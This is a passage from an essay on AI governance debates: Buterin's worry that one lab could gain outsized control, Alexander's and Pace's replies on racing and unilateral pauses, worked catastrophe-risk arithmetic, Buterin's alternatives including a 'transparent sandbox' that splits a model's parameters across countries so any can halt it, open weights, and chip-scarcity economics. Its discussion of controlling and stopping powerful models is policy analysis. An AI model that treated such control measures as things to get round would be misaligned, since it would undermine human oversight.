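Secrecy would also make the fourth step difficult, because the better rivals hide their progress, the less of its lead the leading company can safely use. Suppose it believes its rivals are between three and nine months behind. To be confident of releasing its AI first, it has to finish within three months, even though its true lead may be nine.

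Buterin's concern about control doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Even if AI turns out to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution, he doesn't want a small group in one country to decide who will be a second-class citizen of the new world. EconoTimes reports that he finds the leading labs' plans for sharing wealth too focused on their own countries. The plans contain no enforceable promise to people elsewhere.

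### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered that he had never preferred a race (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). His first choice is a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts the risk that those companies will fail to agree. But he denies that people who tried and failed to get a fair bargain should then press the better side to surrender.

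He compared this with asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Ben Pace offered different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

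The comparisons differ in how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory would not threaten Ukrainians, but a successful coup by the militia might be almost as bad as one by the cartels. The disagreement about plan C is therefore largely about how much safer the careful company's AI would be.

For example, suppose AI from a careless company has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI from a careful company has a 20% chance. If the careful company stays in the race, it wins 70% of the time, and the overall risk is 26% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%). If it quits, a careless company wins and the risk is 40%. But quitting might also slow the race or alarm governments into acting. Those effects would have to remove more than a third of the risk to justify quitting. If the careful company's AI were nearly as dangerous, with a 35% chance of catastrophe, staying would reduce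 the risk only to 36.5%, and even a modest effect on governments would justify quitting.

A company can pause without leaving the race for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose only some of its lead. It could also define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. But it is difficult to tell whether the pause has worked, because a rival may say encouraging things while it continues to train.

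Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, harshly criticizes Alexander's arguments but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear, because Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. Buterin's objection to plan C is persuasive as a warning against making it the main plan. Companies that expect to need a lead later have a reason to race now, which makes the agreement Alexander prefers harder to reach. But Alexander is right that things could get worse if a careful company stops and nobody else does.

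### Buterin's alternatives

Buterin's alternatives would prevent any one organization from having the kind of power that plan C requires. The first is to spread defensive tools widely, in line with d/acc. If hospitals and small countries can find and fix weaknesses in their own software, they depend less on a leading lab's goodwill. For this to work, the defenses have to be ready before superintelligence arrives.

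He also suggests a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a powerful model's parameters between jurisdictions. Suppose three countries each hold a third. To answer a question, the machines in one country do their part of the calculation and send the result to the next. No country could run the model alone, and, as with the pause button, any of them could stop it, in this case by disconnecting its machines. The model would also be slow. If each transfer took a tenth of a second and each word needed three transfers, it would write about three words a second for each user. The split would give no protection if the company that trained the model had kept a complete copy.

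Open-weight access is the most contentious of his proposals. EconoTimes reports that he argues published models reduce the closed labs' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. A country that can download a strong model doesn't need an American company's permission to use one. But developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a later pause couldn't stop its use.

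Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody expected, and that some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. In early December the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in cryptography. When an unexpected ability appears first in a closed model, its developer can warn others before attackers have it. If the developer published the model, attackers and defenders would get the ability on the same day, and replacing vulnerable software takes much longer than downloading a model. Waiting to publish a model after testing it would give defenders some of that time and still let everyone have the model eventually.

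Buterin's remaining proposals are cryptographic checks and international oversight. Both fit well with a negotiated slowdown, because countries are more likely to accept limits they can verify and help supervise. They also fit his view that safety should not depend on one organization's promise to use superintelligence kindly.

### Who gains when chips stay scarce?

A slowdown in data center construction could keep power more spread out or protect the companies that already own the chips, depending on who would have bought the new ones. Suppose the largest companies own 70% of the world's AI chips, and the total would otherwise triple. If they would have bought 80% of the new chips, their share would rise to about 77%, so a complete halt would keep them from becoming more dominant. If they would have bought only 60%, their share would fall to about 63%, so a halt would protect them from smaller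 rivals.

Whether a slowdown favors large companies therefore depends on its cause. If lenders get nervous, the neoclouds stop building first, and the large companies buy a bigger share of the new chips and perhaps the failed neoclouds' old ones. A state ban applies to large and small developers alike, but a large company is more likely to have another site ready. A national moratorium would treat them more equally, but it would also preserve the existing differences between them.

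Scarcity also makes existing chips more valuable. A company that rents out a million chips around the clock would earn an extra $4.4 billion a year if a shortage raised the price from $2 to $2.50 an hour. Much of that would come from AI developers that don't own enough chips. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer with plenty of its own chips might still train for $10 billion while its rival had to pay $16 billion. The rival would hold back, and the first developer would train alone and earn $25 billion.

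Local opponents gain some power when they can refuse a data center, because they can demand lower electricity bills or less noise in exchange for their consent. But this gives them no say in what the company's models can do or who is allowed to use them.

Buterin hopes that people will run AI on their own machines, but the strongest open-weight models still come from developers with large clusters. If those developers could no longer get enough chips, people would have fewer good new models to run. Limits on construction would spread power only if they were tighter for the largest companies than for the developers who publish their models, but Buterin has generally wanted limits to apply equally to everyone.
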